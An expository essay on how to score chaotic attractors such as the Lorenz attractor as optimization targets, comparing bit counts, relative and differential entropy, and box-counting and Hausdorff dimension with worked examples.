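# How small is a chaotic target? Fractal dimension, natural measure and bits of optimization

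## Chaotic attractors as targets, and how their size became a question

An attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from many different starting points and then stays on. For a pendulum with friction, it is the state of hanging straight down at rest. Mathematicians have used the idea since the middle of the twentieth century to describe where systems end up. More recently, people trying to define "optimization" precisely have borrowed it. They say a system optimizes when it carries a wide range of starting states into a small set of target states, and that a smaller target means more optimization. Chaotic attractors are awkward targets because their volume is usually zero, even though they have enough room for orbits to wander forever without repeating.

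### States, orbits and three kinds of attractor

The state of a system is everything needed to determine what it will do next. A pendulum's state consists of two numbers, its angle and angular speed, so each possible state is a point in a plane. The set of all states is the state space, and d is its number of dimensions. For the pendulum d is 2, and for five particles moving in a box it is 30, because each particle has three position coordinates and three velocity coordinates. A fixed rule moves the point through state space, either continuously (a differential equation) or in jumps (a map). The point's path is its orbit. Since each state has exactly one future, two orbits of a differential equation can approach each other but never merge.

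The basin of attraction is the set of starting states whose orbits converge to a given attractor. Milnor (2006), in *Attractor*, points out that the term "attractor" only describes where typical orbits go and does not imply that a force pulls them there. There is no single agreed definition of an attractor. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, compared several and proposed that a randomly chosen starting state must have a positive chance of converging to the set, and that no smaller closed set may attract practically the same starting states. Many other authors also require some form of stability.

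The simplest attractor is a fixed point. For example, a program can find the square root of 2 by starting from a guess x and repeatedly moving x a small step downhill on the curve (x² − 2)². A guess of 1.0 converges to 1.41421…, and it still does if someone changes x to 1.9 halfway through the run. The state space is a line, and the attractor is one point on it. The curve has a second valley at −√2, so if the steps are small enough, only positive guesses close enough to √2 are safely in its basin, and negative guesses go elsewhere.

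A limit cycle is a closed loop that nearby orbits approach. Milnor gives an example in the plane which, in terms of the distance r from the origin and the angle θ, amounts to

dr/dt = r(1 − r²),  dθ/dt = 2.

The radius r grows inside the unit circle and shrinks outside it, while the point goes round at a steady rate. Every starting state except the origin ends up circling at distance 1. The system never comes to rest, but it has a definite target. If something knocks the point off the circle, it returns, but any change in its angle is permanent. The flow erases one of the two numbers in the starting state and preserves the other. MIT's *Introduction to Strange Attractors*, a set of lecture notes, describes this as a reduction of dimensionality, with a loss of information about the initial conditions.

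In three dimensions, a smooth flow can also have a *strange attractor*. Orbits on it never settle into repetition, and two that start very close together separate exponentially fast until they are about as far apart as the attractor allows. David Ruelle's *What Is a Strange Attractor?* (2006) traces the name to a proposal he and Floris Takens made about turbulence in fluids. The mechanism is usually stretching, which drives neighbouring points apart, combined with folding, which keeps them from escaping. Ruelle's first example is the Hénon map, which sends a point (u, v) of the plane to (v + 1 − 1.4u², 0.3u). The map stretches a certain four-sided region, bends it and lays it back inside itself. After only three rounds, the region looks much like the attractor.

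According to MIT's notes, a chaotic system can both draw orbits in and throw them apart because orbits converge to the attractor but diverge from one another on it.

### A small target, with no criterion for "small"

In 2020 Alex Flint defined an optimizing system in nearly these terms, as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a broader basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. The system doesn't need a mind or a separate part that does the optimizing. The program for √2 qualifies, and so does a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because moving one of them changes the arrangement in which they come to rest.

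Flint equated optimizing systems with dynamical systems that have one or more attractors, and the target set with the attractor. His examples were a fixed point and a limit cycle, but a strange attractor also fits the definition, since it has a broad basin and orbits return to it after a perturbation. It is debatable whether a definition of optimization should include strange attractors. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail, a group that works on formal theories of agents, concedes that very simple systems with attractors are far from ideal examples of optimization, but still accepts that attractors represent optimizers and looks for the more interesting cases among agents.

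Flint suggested quantifying how large a disturbance the system can absorb, how cleanly it divides into an engine and an object of optimization, and how easily a tiny change would give it a different target. He did not list the size of the target, yet it matters in some of his own cases. A capped bottle of water does not qualify, partly because its target set is no smaller than its basin. The universe on its way to thermal equilibrium does not qualify, or qualifies only extremely weakly, because nearly all possible states are already close to equilibrium.

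One commenter complained that the definition gave no criteria for the extent and relative size of the basin and the target. Another wondered whether a target with one state fewer than the whole space would still count, and whether to compute a ratio of measures. A third gave a more damaging example, in which any number of dummy variables are added to a system, along with a rule that resets them all to zero at every step. The basin becomes enormous while the target stays the same size, so a trivial system looks like a powerful optimizer. No formula for relative size solves this problem by itself, because the size of the basin depends on which variables someone chose to include in the state space.

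### Counting the smallness in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described a way to measure a target's size in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His method starts with a preference ordering over outcomes. The target's relative size is the number of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, divided by the total number of outcomes. The optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction.

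*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with eight possible outcomes. If a process achieves the second best, 2/8 of the outcomes are at least that good, so the process has exerted log₂ 4 = 2 bits of optimization. Achieving the best outcome would take 3 bits, and the worst 0. Each additional bit halves the size of the target, so a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

An attractor comes with no preferences attached, but a crude ordering is enough to connect the two ideas: rank every state on the attractor above every state off it. Then

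bits of optimization = log₂ (size of the basin / size of the target).

When there are finitely many states, "size" can be a count. Counting doesn't work for continuous states, because a line segment an inch long has as many points as one a mile long. Yudkowsky allowed for this case by integrating over a measure on the space of outcomes instead. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes that measure to be a default probability distribution, so 2 bits means a one-in-four chance of doing as well by default. The result depends heavily on the choice of default. One commenter on that essay argued that finding the right distribution is basically the entire problem, since it already determines which outcomes are easy and which are hard.

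When nothing else is known about a system in a bounded region of continuous space, the obvious first choice is to treat equal volumes as equally likely. This works well for some targets. Suppose Milnor's flow starts somewhere in a square of side 4 centered on the origin, and the target is to be within 0.01 of the unit circle. The square has area 16 and the ring around the circle has area 0.126, so the target is worth almost exactly 7 bits.

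### Why the Lorenz attractor has no volume

Volume here means Lebesgue measure, which extends ordinary length, area and volume to sets of any reasonable shape in any number of dimensions. If we cover a set with boxes and add up their volumes, the total depends on the boxes we choose. The set's Lebesgue measure is the greatest number that none of these totals falls below. A set has zero volume if the totals can be made as close to zero as we like. For example, a circle in the plane has zero area because squares of side s can cover it with a total area roughly proportional to s, and s can be as small as we like.

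A set with zero volume can still contain as many points as a set with positive volume. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, gave the example of the numbers between 0 and 1 whose decimal digits are all zeros and ones. There are as many of these as there are numbers in the whole interval. But there are only 2ⁿ choices for the first n digits, so the set fits inside 2ⁿ intervals of length 10⁻ⁿ. Their total length is (1/5)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

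He needed the illustration for an attractor. Lorenz, a meteorologist, had reduced a model of convection, in a layer of fluid warmer at the bottom than at the top, to three equations:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X stands for the strength of the convection, Y for the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and Z for the departure of the vertical temperature profile from a straight line. Lorenz chose the parameters σ = 10, r = 28 and b = 8/3, which are now standard. With these values the system has three steady states, all unstable, so a typical orbit doesn't settle into any of them. Lorenz also showed that every orbit eventually enters a certain bounded region and remains there.

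He computed one orbit numerically, in steps of 0.01 time units, on a computer that took about a second per step. For about 1,650 steps, after an early burst, the solution mostly spiralled slowly outwards around one of the two states of steady convection. Then it crossed to the other, came back, and kept switching between the two spirals at irregular intervals.

What happens to volume under these equations takes one line to work out. The divergence of a flow is the rate at which a small volume carried along by it grows, as a proportion of itself, and it equals the sum of the rates at which each velocity changes with its own coordinate. Here dX/dt contributes −σ, dY/dt contributes −1 and dZ/dt contributes −b:

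−(10 + 1 + 8/3) = −13.67.

The rate of contraction doesn't depend on X, Y or Z, so it is the same everywhere. Any region of starting states with volume V(0) has volume V(0)e^(−13.67t) at time t, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Lorenz equations*. The volume halves about every five of Lorenz's computing steps. Lorenz calculated that it shrinks to 0.00007 of its original size over one typical circuit of a spiral.

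The flow maps the attractor exactly onto itself, so the attractor's volume stays constant. But the flow also shrinks any volume by the factor e^(−13.67t) over a time t. The attractor is bounded, so its volume is finite, and a finite volume can meet both conditions only if it is zero.

The motion continues despite this. A shrinking volume need not shrink to a point; Lorenz remarked that it may flatten into a surface. Here it flattens in one direction while it stretches in another. Two orbits that start a millionth of a unit apart on the attractor are typically about one unit apart after 15 time units (the average rate of separation is a Lyapunov exponent). Over the same time, the volume of any blob of starting states shrinks by a factor of around 10⁸⁹.

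The plotted orbit seemed to lie on two surfaces that merged into one. Orbits cannot merge, so Lorenz reasoned that the apparent single sheet had to be two sheets extremely close together. Following those two sheets around another circuit gives four, then eight, and eventually an infinite stack of surfaces. A line through the stack meets it in a set like the numbers whose decimal digits are all zeros and ones. Lorenz cautioned that his conclusions about nonperiodic motion rested on a finite stretch of numerical solution and were not proved, but the zero volume doesn't depend on the numerics.

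### Chaos without contraction

The zero volume comes from contraction, not from chaos. Physicists call a system whose flow contracts volume *dissipative*, and Dorfman (2010), in *Sinai–Ruelle–Bowen (SRB) and Gibbs measures*, describes fractal attractors as typically having zero Lebesgue measure. Some chaotic targets do have volume. One example in Milnor's 1985 paper is the map that sends x to (3√3/2)(x − x³). The interval from −1 to 1 consists of two chaotic attractors, which together draw in points from slightly outside it. A short calculation puts the edges of the basin at about ±1.177. The target is thus 2 units long in a basin of 2.354, so the plain count gives a finite answer, about a quarter of a bit. The attractors can have volume here because the map folds the line over and sends several points to the same place, which the flow of a differential equation like Lorenz's cannot do.

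Systems that conserve energy, such as a pendulum without friction, are at the other extreme. *Liouville's Theorem*, a textbook section, explains that a flow obeying Hamilton's equations (the standard form of the laws of motion for such systems) can distort a region of state space to any degree but never changes its volume. A broad basin therefore cannot drain into a smaller target. In Milnor's terms, every attractor of a volume-preserving system coincides with its own basin, apart from a set of zero volume, so reaching it counts as 0 bits of optimization.

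MathWorld gives a different reason why conservative systems lack attractors: their motion is periodic. But conservative motion isn't always periodic. The standard map, a textbook model of energy-conserving chaos, preserves area exactly and still has orbits that never repeat. Periodic motion isn't sufficient for an attractor either. Flint at one point gave a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, but an ideal satellite that is nudged moves to a new orbit and stays there. Flint also said that the satellite is not an optimizing system, which is correct.

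Dissipative systems are consistent with volume-preserving laws of motion because they describe only part of a larger system. Lorenz's three variables leave out the molecules of the fluid, and friction and heat conduction pass the missing volume on to them. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a single switch. Forcing it to 1 when it might have been 0 requires moving one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about. Optimization in the variables one tracks is therefore compatible with Liouville's theorem.

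The Lorenz attractor is therefore a legitimate target by Flint's definition, and Yudkowsky's formula is the natural way to score it. For the basin, we can take the bounded region that every orbit enters, which has a finite volume. But the attractor's volume, the denominator in the formula, is zero. Fixed points and limit cycles also have zero volume, but a system at a known fixed point has nothing left to vary, while a system on the Lorenz attractor could be in any of infinitely many states on infinitely many sheets. This raises the question of how many bits to assign to a target of zero volume.

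## Why a target of zero volume scores infinitely many bits

The ring around the circle in Milnor's flow was worth 7 bits because it had some width. If the system must end within 0.001 of the circle instead of 0.01, the target is worth 10.3 bits, and at 0.0001 it is worth 13.6. Every tenfold narrowing adds another 3.3 bits without limit, so the circle itself scores

log₂ (16 / 0) = ∞.

Every target with zero volume gets the same infinite score, whatever its shape. *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, a lecture note, lists four kinds of attractor for a contracting flow in three dimensions: a point, a closed loop, a torus (the surface of a doughnut) and a strange attractor. All four have zero volume, so the formula cannot rank them. Adding a finite number of bits to an infinite score doesn't change it either. A basin a thousand times larger should add about 10 bits, and requiring the Lorenz orbit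 to be on the side where X is positive should add one bit, since the equations are symmetric between the two sides, but the score is infinite with or without these changes.

### Counting points instead of volume

Counting points can't measure how small an attractor is, just as it can't for a line segment. DragonGod's *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* gives the example of an algorithm that starts from any positive number and converges to a small interval around a square root. If the interval runs from 1.41 to 1.42, the rule y = (x − 1.41)/(1.42 − x) pairs each x inside it with a different positive number y and leaves no positive number out. The target therefore has as many points as the basin, although the algorithm has clearly achieved something. The Lorenz attractor has the same problem, because even a short piece of one orbit is a curve, and a curve has as many points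 as all of three-dimensional space.

A reader suggested using numerosity, a way of counting infinite sets that always makes a part smaller than the whole. DragonGod instead measured size by probability. If the starting guess is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling in the interval, which counts as about 10 bits. DragonGod adds that a basin can contain more states than the target and still be less probable. Moving from such a basin into the target isn't optimization, because it was likely to happen anyway.

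Probability solves the problem for an interval, but not for a single point. Under the same distribution, the chance of hitting √2 exactly is zero, so the score is infinite again.

### Accepting the infinity

Alex Altair, who works on formal theories of agents, argues in the comments to *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) that a target does deserve infinitely many bits in one special case. The draft applies Yudkowsky's formula to a single state, using a prior probability over states, and calls the result the state's *absolute optimization*. A state chosen at random has an even chance of scoring at least one bit, so Altair expects to care more about *relative optimization*, the difference between the scores of two states. He compares this to voltage, which only has meaning as a difference between two points.

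A commenter asked about events that have probability zero but happen anyway, such as drawing one particular real number between 0 and 1. Altair replied with a ranking in which smaller numbers are better. A draw of 0.25 then scores 2 bits, because a quarter of all draws would do at least as well. Only a draw of exactly 0 scores infinitely many bits, and Altair thinks this is correct because such a draw would be infinitely surprising.

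That is harmless for random draws, since nobody will ever draw exactly 0. But a marble in a bowl with friction converges to a single point, its attractor, from anywhere in the bowl, so it would get the infinite score every time. Since every such system gets the same score, the score can't distinguish between them. Relative optimization fails as well, because the difference between the scores of two states on the attractor is infinity minus infinity.

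It is also doubtful that a system like Lorenz's ever scores infinitely many bits. Its orbits cannot merge, and the attractor consists of whole orbits, so an orbit that starts off the attractor gets closer to it but never reaches it.

### Ranking the states

In Altair's example, every number except the best one had a finite score. This suggests using a ranking that doesn't depend on the attractor. The states at least as good as the one reached can then fill a large volume even if the attractor has zero volume.

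Suppose someone who wants vigorous convection ranks the states of Lorenz's system by the absolute value of X, and the reference measure is uniform over a box in which X runs from −20 to 20. A state on the attractor with X = 10 scores 1 bit, because half the box is at least as good. A state with X = −15 scores 2 bits, and a state with X = 0 scores 0 bits.

These scores belong to individual states, and on a strange attractor they keep changing. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) explains why a ranking alone isn't enough to combine them into one score. A ranking shows which of two states is better, but not by how much, so there is nothing to average. We could use the state at one chosen moment, the best state or the median state, but each is a further arbitrary choice. Altair's bits are numbers, so we can average them, although the essay points out that optimizing then becomes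 the same as maximizing a reward. In the convection example, the average would measure how vigorous the convection is, not how small the attractor is.

A bigger difficulty is that Lorenz's equations don't rank states. If every state on the attractor ties for first place, the score is infinite. If we rank states by their distance from the attractor, the score is finite at each moment but grows without limit as the orbit converges. A ranking invented afterwards can produce almost any score because, as Dovetail notes, we can always claim that a system was optimizing for whatever it did.

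*Measuring Optimization Power* offers a safeguard against invented rankings. Suppose 30 coin flips give a random-looking string, and someone claims that a mind wanted that exact string. Yudkowsky's test is whether stating what the mind wants shortens the description of what happens. It doesn't here, because specifying the string itself takes 30 bits. A strange attractor does much better on this test, since three short equations specify Lorenz's target. Yudkowsky also considers talk of optimization useful when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps on the way, and a strange attractor fits that description. The safeguard rules out arbitrary targets, but the attractor's score is still infinite.

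### Appealing to finite precision

Computers and measuring instruments distinguish only finitely many states, so perhaps the infinity never arises in practice. Flint treats his program for √2 this way in *The ground of optimization*, where the basin is every floating-point number the computer can represent and the target is one of them.

This gives a finite count, but the count depends mostly on the number format. Python stores such a number in 64 bits, so the target is worth at most 64 bits of optimization. With 32-bit numbers, it would be worth at most 32. The representable numbers are also very unevenly spaced, with about half between −1 and 1, so counting them is a poor substitute for measuring length. Rounding distorts a strange attractor even more. A deterministic program with finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state, so the computed orbit ends in a cycle whose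 length depends on the rounding.

Physics has a less arbitrary unit of volume for positions and momenta. John Baez explains in *What is entropy* (2024) that Planck's constant provides it, and that the entropy of a classical gas is undefined without such a unit. But Lorenz's variables are not positions and momenta, so Planck's constant doesn't set a smallest cell for them.

The commenter who asked Altair about zero probabilities had already objected to this reply. The commenter argued that a sound framework should also work in a world with infinite precision, and that in any case we measure surprise relative to our model of the world. A reader of *Dealing with infinite entropy*, another of Altair's essays, added that continuous mathematics is useful even if the world is discrete. We use it to describe a world whose grain is of unknown size and much too fine to observe, so a count that depends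 on the grain size would be unusable.

### Relative entropy

So far, the target has been a set whose states all count equally. *Relative entropy*, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions instead. Let P describe where the system ends up, and let M be the reference measure. For finitely many states a,

D(P‖M) = Σ P(a) log₂ (P(a) / M(a)).

If M is uniform over eight states and P is uniform over two of them, the relative entropy is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits, the same as the simple count. It also works when the system visits some parts of the target more than others.

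*Optimisation measures* (2023), the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, presents Scott Garrabrant's proposal to use relative entropy to measure how much an action disturbs the default distribution. An action gets credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility, so wasted effort doesn't count. The essay assumes that there are finitely many outcomes, so it doesn't cover zero-volume targets.

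For continuous states, *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) gives the general definition. We divide the states into finitely many cells, compute the sum above for the cells, and take the least upper bound over all such divisions.

Lorenz's set of numbers with only zeros and ones as decimal digits shows what goes wrong. Let M be uniform between 0 and 1, and let P choose each digit by a fair coin flip. If we sort numbers by their first n digits, P gives probability 2⁻ⁿ to each of 2ⁿ cells, while M gives each of those cells only 10⁻ⁿ. The relative entropy at this level of detail is

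log₂ (10ⁿ / 2ⁿ) = n log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32n bits.

Each further digit adds 2.32 bits, so the least upper bound is infinite.

The relative entropy is also infinite whenever P is concentrated on a set to which M gives probability zero. We can cover the set with cells whose total reference probability δ is as small as we like, and the relative entropy is at least log₂(1/δ). It is infinite even if P gives the set a probability of only 1%. Garrabrant's minimum can still be finite if some milder distribution achieves the same expected utility. But if only states on the attractor have any utility, and the system is certain to be there, no milder distribution achieves the same expected utility.

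The score would be finite under a reference measure that gives the attractor positive probability, but we would need to know the attractor before choosing that measure.

### Differential entropy

Another approach is to measure how uncertain we are about the state before and after the system converges. Ordinary entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify a state, and identifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many. The usual replacement for a probability density p is *differential entropy*:

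h = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx.

Altair interprets it as the number of bits needed to locate x within a range of size 1. For a uniform distribution over a volume V, it equals log₂ V. The square in Milnor's example has area 16, so its entropy is 4 bits, while the ring has area 0.126 and an entropy of about −3 bits. The difference is the 7 bits of optimization. A negative value means we already know the state to within less than one unit of area. According to *Redefinition of the Boltzmann-Gibbs-Shannon Entropy in Systems with Continuous States*, this entropy has no lower bound, whereas the entropy of a system with discrete states is never below zero.

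*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) applies this to sets of zero volume by thickening the set by a small amount ε, spreading probability evenly over the thickened set, and letting ε go to zero. The volume then goes to zero, so its logarithm goes to −∞. Subtracting −∞ from the 4 bits of the square again gives infinity.

Infinities of this kind can sometimes cancel. Altair shows that as we divide a line into finer steps, the number of bits needed to name a step includes a term that grows without limit. This term is the same for every smooth density, so the difference between two densities' bit counts stays finite. He compares the counts to skyscrapers with no ground floor, whose roofs still differ by a definite number of storeys.

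The cancellation fails between a basin and an attractor of lower dimension. Locating a point in a square to n binary places takes about 2n bits, but locating a point on a circle takes about n, so the difference keeps growing with n.

*Entropy and Source Coding for Integer-Dimensional Singular Random Variables* (2015) avoids the divergence by measuring curves by length and surfaces by area. A uniform distribution on the unit circle then has log₂ 2π = 2.65 bits, and one on a circle with twice the radius has 3.65. We can compare circles this way, but not a circle with a surface, because length and area have different units. Strange attractors typically have non-integer dimension, and for such sets the paper suggests that only upper and lower entropies are possible, instead of a single value.

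### Stopping at a finite resolution or a finite time

Physicists encountered the same divergence in the Gibbs entropy, which is essentially differential entropy over a system's state space. Giovanni Gallavotti writes in *Nonequilibrium and Irreversibility* (2025) that the Gibbs entropy of a dissipative system can only be −∞ and forever decreasing, although its rate of decrease is well defined. Gilbert and Dorfman, in *Entropy Production*, interpret the decrease as a gain in information, because we learn more about where the state is as it approaches the attractor. But they object that this interpretation assumes we can locate a state with unlimited precision.

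One repair is therefore to set a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a single point in Milnor's square scores 15.6 bits and the circle scores 7, so the formula can rank them again. However, the scores depend on the tolerance chosen. William Hoover makes the corresponding point about the Gibbs entropy of steady states in *Liouville's theorems, Gibbs' entropy, and multifractal distributions for nonequilibrium steady states* (1998). Averaging over finite cells makes the entropy finite, but its value then depends on the logarithm of the cell size.

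The other way to get a finite count is to fix a time. Fouxon (2011), in *Construction and description of the stationary measure of weakly dissipative dynamical systems*, follows an initially uniform distribution and finds that its density becomes singular only in the limit of infinite time. In Lorenz's system, such a distribution gains 19.7 bits per time unit, or about 296 bits after 15 units. The count stays finite if either the time or the resolution is fixed, and becomes infinite only when both are taken to their limits together.

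## Box-counting dimension: the size of the target as a set of points

As the tolerance shrinks, the score of a zero-volume target grows at a rate that depends on the target. In Milnor's square, a tolerance ten times smaller adds 3.3 bits for the circle but 6.6 bits for a single point. The score grows without limit, but its growth rate stays finite, so the rate can rank targets that the plain count cannot. Box-counting dimension extends this growth rate to strange attractors.

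### Counting boxes

Let the basin be a cube with sides of length 1 (or a square, if d is 2). The resolution ε is then a fraction of the basin's side length. A resolution of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits, because log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9.

Let N(ε) be the smallest number of boxes of side ε that cover the target. A point needs one box, a straight line across the cube needs 1/ε, and a flat sheet across it needs 1/ε². In each case the exponent of 1/ε is the ordinary dimension. The box-counting dimension is this exponent for any bounded set that has one:

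D0 = limit of log N(ε) / log(1/ε) as ε goes to 0.

In other words, N(ε) grows roughly as ε^(−D0), and D0 need not be a whole number. The standard example is the Cantor set. Start with the interval from 0 to 1, remove the middle third, remove the middle third of each remaining piece, and carry on forever. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ pieces of length 3⁻ⁿ, so

D0 = log 2ⁿ / log 3ⁿ = ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.631.

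For Lorenz's set of numbers with only zeros and ones as decimal digits, the pieces are 10⁻ⁿ long and the dimension is only 0.301.

Farmer, Ott and Yorke (1982), in *The Dimension of Chaotic Attractors*, call this quantity the capacity and credit it to Kolmogorov. They point out that the boxes don't need to be in the best positions. In the plane, a fixed grid needs at most four times as many boxes as the best arrangement, so using one changes a score by at most 2 bits and doesn't change D0.

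### From boxes to bits

The basin contains ε^(−d) boxes, so it takes d·log₂(1/ε) bits to name one of them. Naming one of the N(ε) boxes that cover the target takes about D0·log₂(1/ε) bits. The difference is the number of bits of optimization at resolution ε:

bits(ε) = (d − D0) log₂(1/ε) + constant.

The factor d − D0, called the dimension deficit, is the number of bits of smallness the target gains for each bit of resolution.

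We can get the same formula from volume by thickening the target, which means adding every state within ε of it. N(ε) boxes cover the target. If we make each box three times as wide around the same centre, the boxes cover the thickened target too, so its volume is at most N(ε)·(3ε)^d. For a lower limit, we choose as many points in the target as we can while keeping them all more than 2ε apart. The balls of radius ε around these points don't overlap and lie inside the thickened target. There are at least a fixed fraction of N(ε) balls, each with a volume proportional to ε^d. The thickened volume is therefore between two fixed multiples of N(ε)·ε^d, so it scales as ε^(d − D0).

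For Lorenz's decimal set the deficit is 1 − 0.301 = 0.699. One more decimal digit of resolution is 3.32 bits, so the deficit is 0.699 × 3.32 = 2.32 bits per digit, the same value that relative entropy gave for this set.

### What the constant holds

In Milnor's flow, the basin is a square of side 4, so a tolerance of 0.01 is a resolution of 0.0025, or 8.64 bits. The circle has a deficit of 1, so the first term of the formula is 8.64 bits. But the ring was worth 7 bits, and the difference comes from the circle's length. If the side of the square is the unit of length, the circle is π/2 long and the ring is 2ε wide. Its area is therefore πε, and

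bits(ε) = log₂(1/ε) − log₂ π = 8.64 − 1.65 = 6.99.

In three dimensions, a smooth curve of length L thickens into a tube of volume about πε²L, and a surface of area S thickens into a slab of volume about 2εS. Doubling the length or the area lowers the score by one bit at every resolution. A strange attractor has no length or area in this sense, but its overall extent still affects the constant. If we shrink the Lorenz attractor to half its width inside the same basin, its score rises by D0, or about 2 bits.

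The constant also includes the finite adjustments that made no difference when the score was infinite. Requiring the Lorenz orbit to be on the side where X is positive halves the number of boxes and adds one bit. A basin with a thousand times the volume adds 10 bits if the absolute tolerance stays the same.

The formula doesn't solve the problem of dummy variables. Each variable that the system resets to zero raises d by 1 and leaves D0 unchanged, so at 20 bits of resolution it adds 20 bits to the score even though the system does nothing new.

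### Four attractors at 20 bits of resolution

The table applies the first term of the formula, at resolution ε = 2⁻²⁰, to the four kinds of attractor that a contracting flow can have in three dimensions. Each score is correct up to a constant that depends on the target.

| Target | D0 | Deficit | Bits at 20 bits of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 0 | 3 | 60 |
| Limit cycle | 1 | 2 | 40 |
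| Torus | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Lorenz attractor | about 2.06 | 0.94 | 18.8 |

A lecture handout from Harvard gives two values for the dimension of the Lorenz attractor, 2.05 from Doering and Gibbon and 2.0627160 from Viswanath. The choice between them changes the score by only a quarter of a bit.

The Lorenz attractor is the largest target in the table, but it is barely larger than a smooth surface. Viswanath (2004), in *The fractal property of the Lorenz attractor*, plotted its infinite stack of sheets by computing periodic orbits to very high precision. The sheets account for 2 of the attractor's 2.06 dimensions, and the way they stack accounts for the other 0.06. A line through the stack meets the attractor in a set of dimension 0.06, which takes roughly 2^(0.06 × 20) = 2.3 boxes to cover at 20 bits of resolution. At that resolution, about a millionth of the basin's width, an observer would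 see only about two sheets, which helps explain why Lorenz's plotted surfaces seemed to merge.

The 1.2-bit difference between the last two rows is therefore fragile, since a torus with 2.3 times the area would lose that much through its constant. The deficit eventually outweighs the constant as the resolution gets finer, but this can take many bits. At 100 bits of resolution, the gap is still only 6 bits.

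### A baker map with gaps

No one can write down the Lorenz attractor exactly, so it helps to have a chaotic system whose boxes we can count by hand. The baker map, named after the kneading of dough, acts on the unit square. It depends on a number p between 0 and 1:

(x, y) goes to (x/3, y/p) if y is below p,

(x, y) goes to (x/3 + 2/3, (y − p)/(1 − p)) otherwise.

The map cuts the square horizontally at height p. It squeezes both slabs to a third of their width and stretches each one vertically to the full height of the square. It then puts the lower slab on the left and the upper slab on the right, leaving the middle third empty. Nearby points move apart vertically and closer together horizontally. The map is chaotic, like the Hénon map, but it cuts the square instead of folding it.

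After one step, every starting state is in one of two vertical strips. After two steps there are four strips, each 1/9 wide, and after n steps there are 2ⁿ strips of width 3⁻ⁿ. Their total area is (2/3)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. In the limit, the strips become the attractor, which is a Cantor set of vertical lines, each spanning the full interval in y.

At ε = 3⁻ⁿ, we need 2ⁿ columns of boxes with 3ⁿ boxes in each, which makes 6ⁿ in total. Hence

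D0 = ln 6 / ln 3 = 1 + ln 2 / ln 3 = 1.631,

and the deficit is 0.369. The square contains 9ⁿ boxes of this size, so the target occupies exactly (2/3)ⁿ of them and the constant is zero. With n = 20, that is about 3 boxes in every 10,000, or 11.7 bits. The strips that contain the system after 20 steps have the same total area, so the count at resolution 3⁻²⁰ equals the count after 20 steps.

The value of p does not affect any of this. It determines how thick the two slabs are before stretching, but both always become full-height strips a third of the square wide. It also affects how often an orbit visits each strip, which D0 does not measure.

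Farmer and colleagues study a more general map, in which the two strips can have different widths a and b. Each strip is a copy of the whole attractor, squeezed horizontally. Covering the left strip with columns of width ε therefore takes as many columns as covering the whole attractor with columns of width ε/a. If the number of columns grows as ε^(−D), adding up the two strips gives

a^D + b^D = 1,

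and the dimension of the attractor is 1 + D. Widths of 1/3 and 1/3 give 1.631 again. An exercise in Caltech's *Singular Measures* uses widths of 0.25 and 0.4, for which the equation gives 1.61. Farmer and colleagues also prove that the factor multiplying ε^(−D) stays between two positive bounds, however small ε becomes. The "constant" in the bit count may therefore wobble as ε changes, but it cannot drift away.

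### The rational numbers and Hausdorff dimension

The rational numbers between 0 and 1 have box-counting dimension D0 = 1, even though their total length is zero. Every interval contains some of them, so covering them takes 1/ε boxes. The deficit is therefore zero, and so is the score at every resolution. To show that their length is zero, we can list them and cover the first with an interval of length δ/2, the second with one of length δ/4, the third with one of length δ/8, and so on. The lengths of these intervals add up to δ, which can be as small as we like.

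Lecture notes from MIT (2020) call this a conceptual problem, since the irrational numbers also have box dimension 1 and fill practically the whole interval. The notes present Hausdorff dimension as the remedy, though it came before box dimension. Hausdorff introduced it in 1919, and Farmer and colleagues treat capacity as a simplified version of it.

Box-counting dimension uses covers made of equal-sized boxes, while Hausdorff dimension allows pieces of any size below some limit. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) defines Hausdorff dimension using a trial exponent s. For each cover, we raise the diameter of every piece to the power s and add up the results. We take the lowest total that any cover can approach, then let the size limit go to zero. The total becomes infinite if s is too small and zero if s is too large, and the Hausdorff dimension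 is the value of s where it switches.

For the rationals, the lengths of the covering intervals are δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, and their s-th powers sum to δ^s/(2^s − 1). This goes to zero with δ for every positive s, so the Hausdorff dimension is 0. *Dimension, entropy and Lyapunov exponents* describes Hausdorff dimension as a notion of size that can distinguish between sets of zero volume, as a measure of small targets must.

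Even so, D0 is more useful here. Suppose a system's target is "any rational number", and we can only tell states apart if they differ by more than ε. Every state is within ε of a rational number, so every state appears to be on target, and hitting it is no achievement. Hausdorff dimension is lower because it allows covers with arbitrarily small pieces, and no single resolution corresponds to such a cover. We count bits at a single value of ε, so we need box-counting.

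The rationals also cannot be an attractor in Milnor's sense, because his attractors are closed sets, which contain every point that their members approach. The smallest closed set containing these rationals is the whole interval from 0 to 1. But closed sets can have a milder version of the problem. One example is the set containing 0 and the points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The gap after 1/n is about 1/n², so the points are less than ε apart once n exceeds 1/√ε. The earlier points need one box each, about 1/√ε in total, and the rest lie in an interval of length √ε, which takes about another 1/√ε boxes to cover. The box dimension is therefore 1/2, although the Hausdorff dimension is 0.

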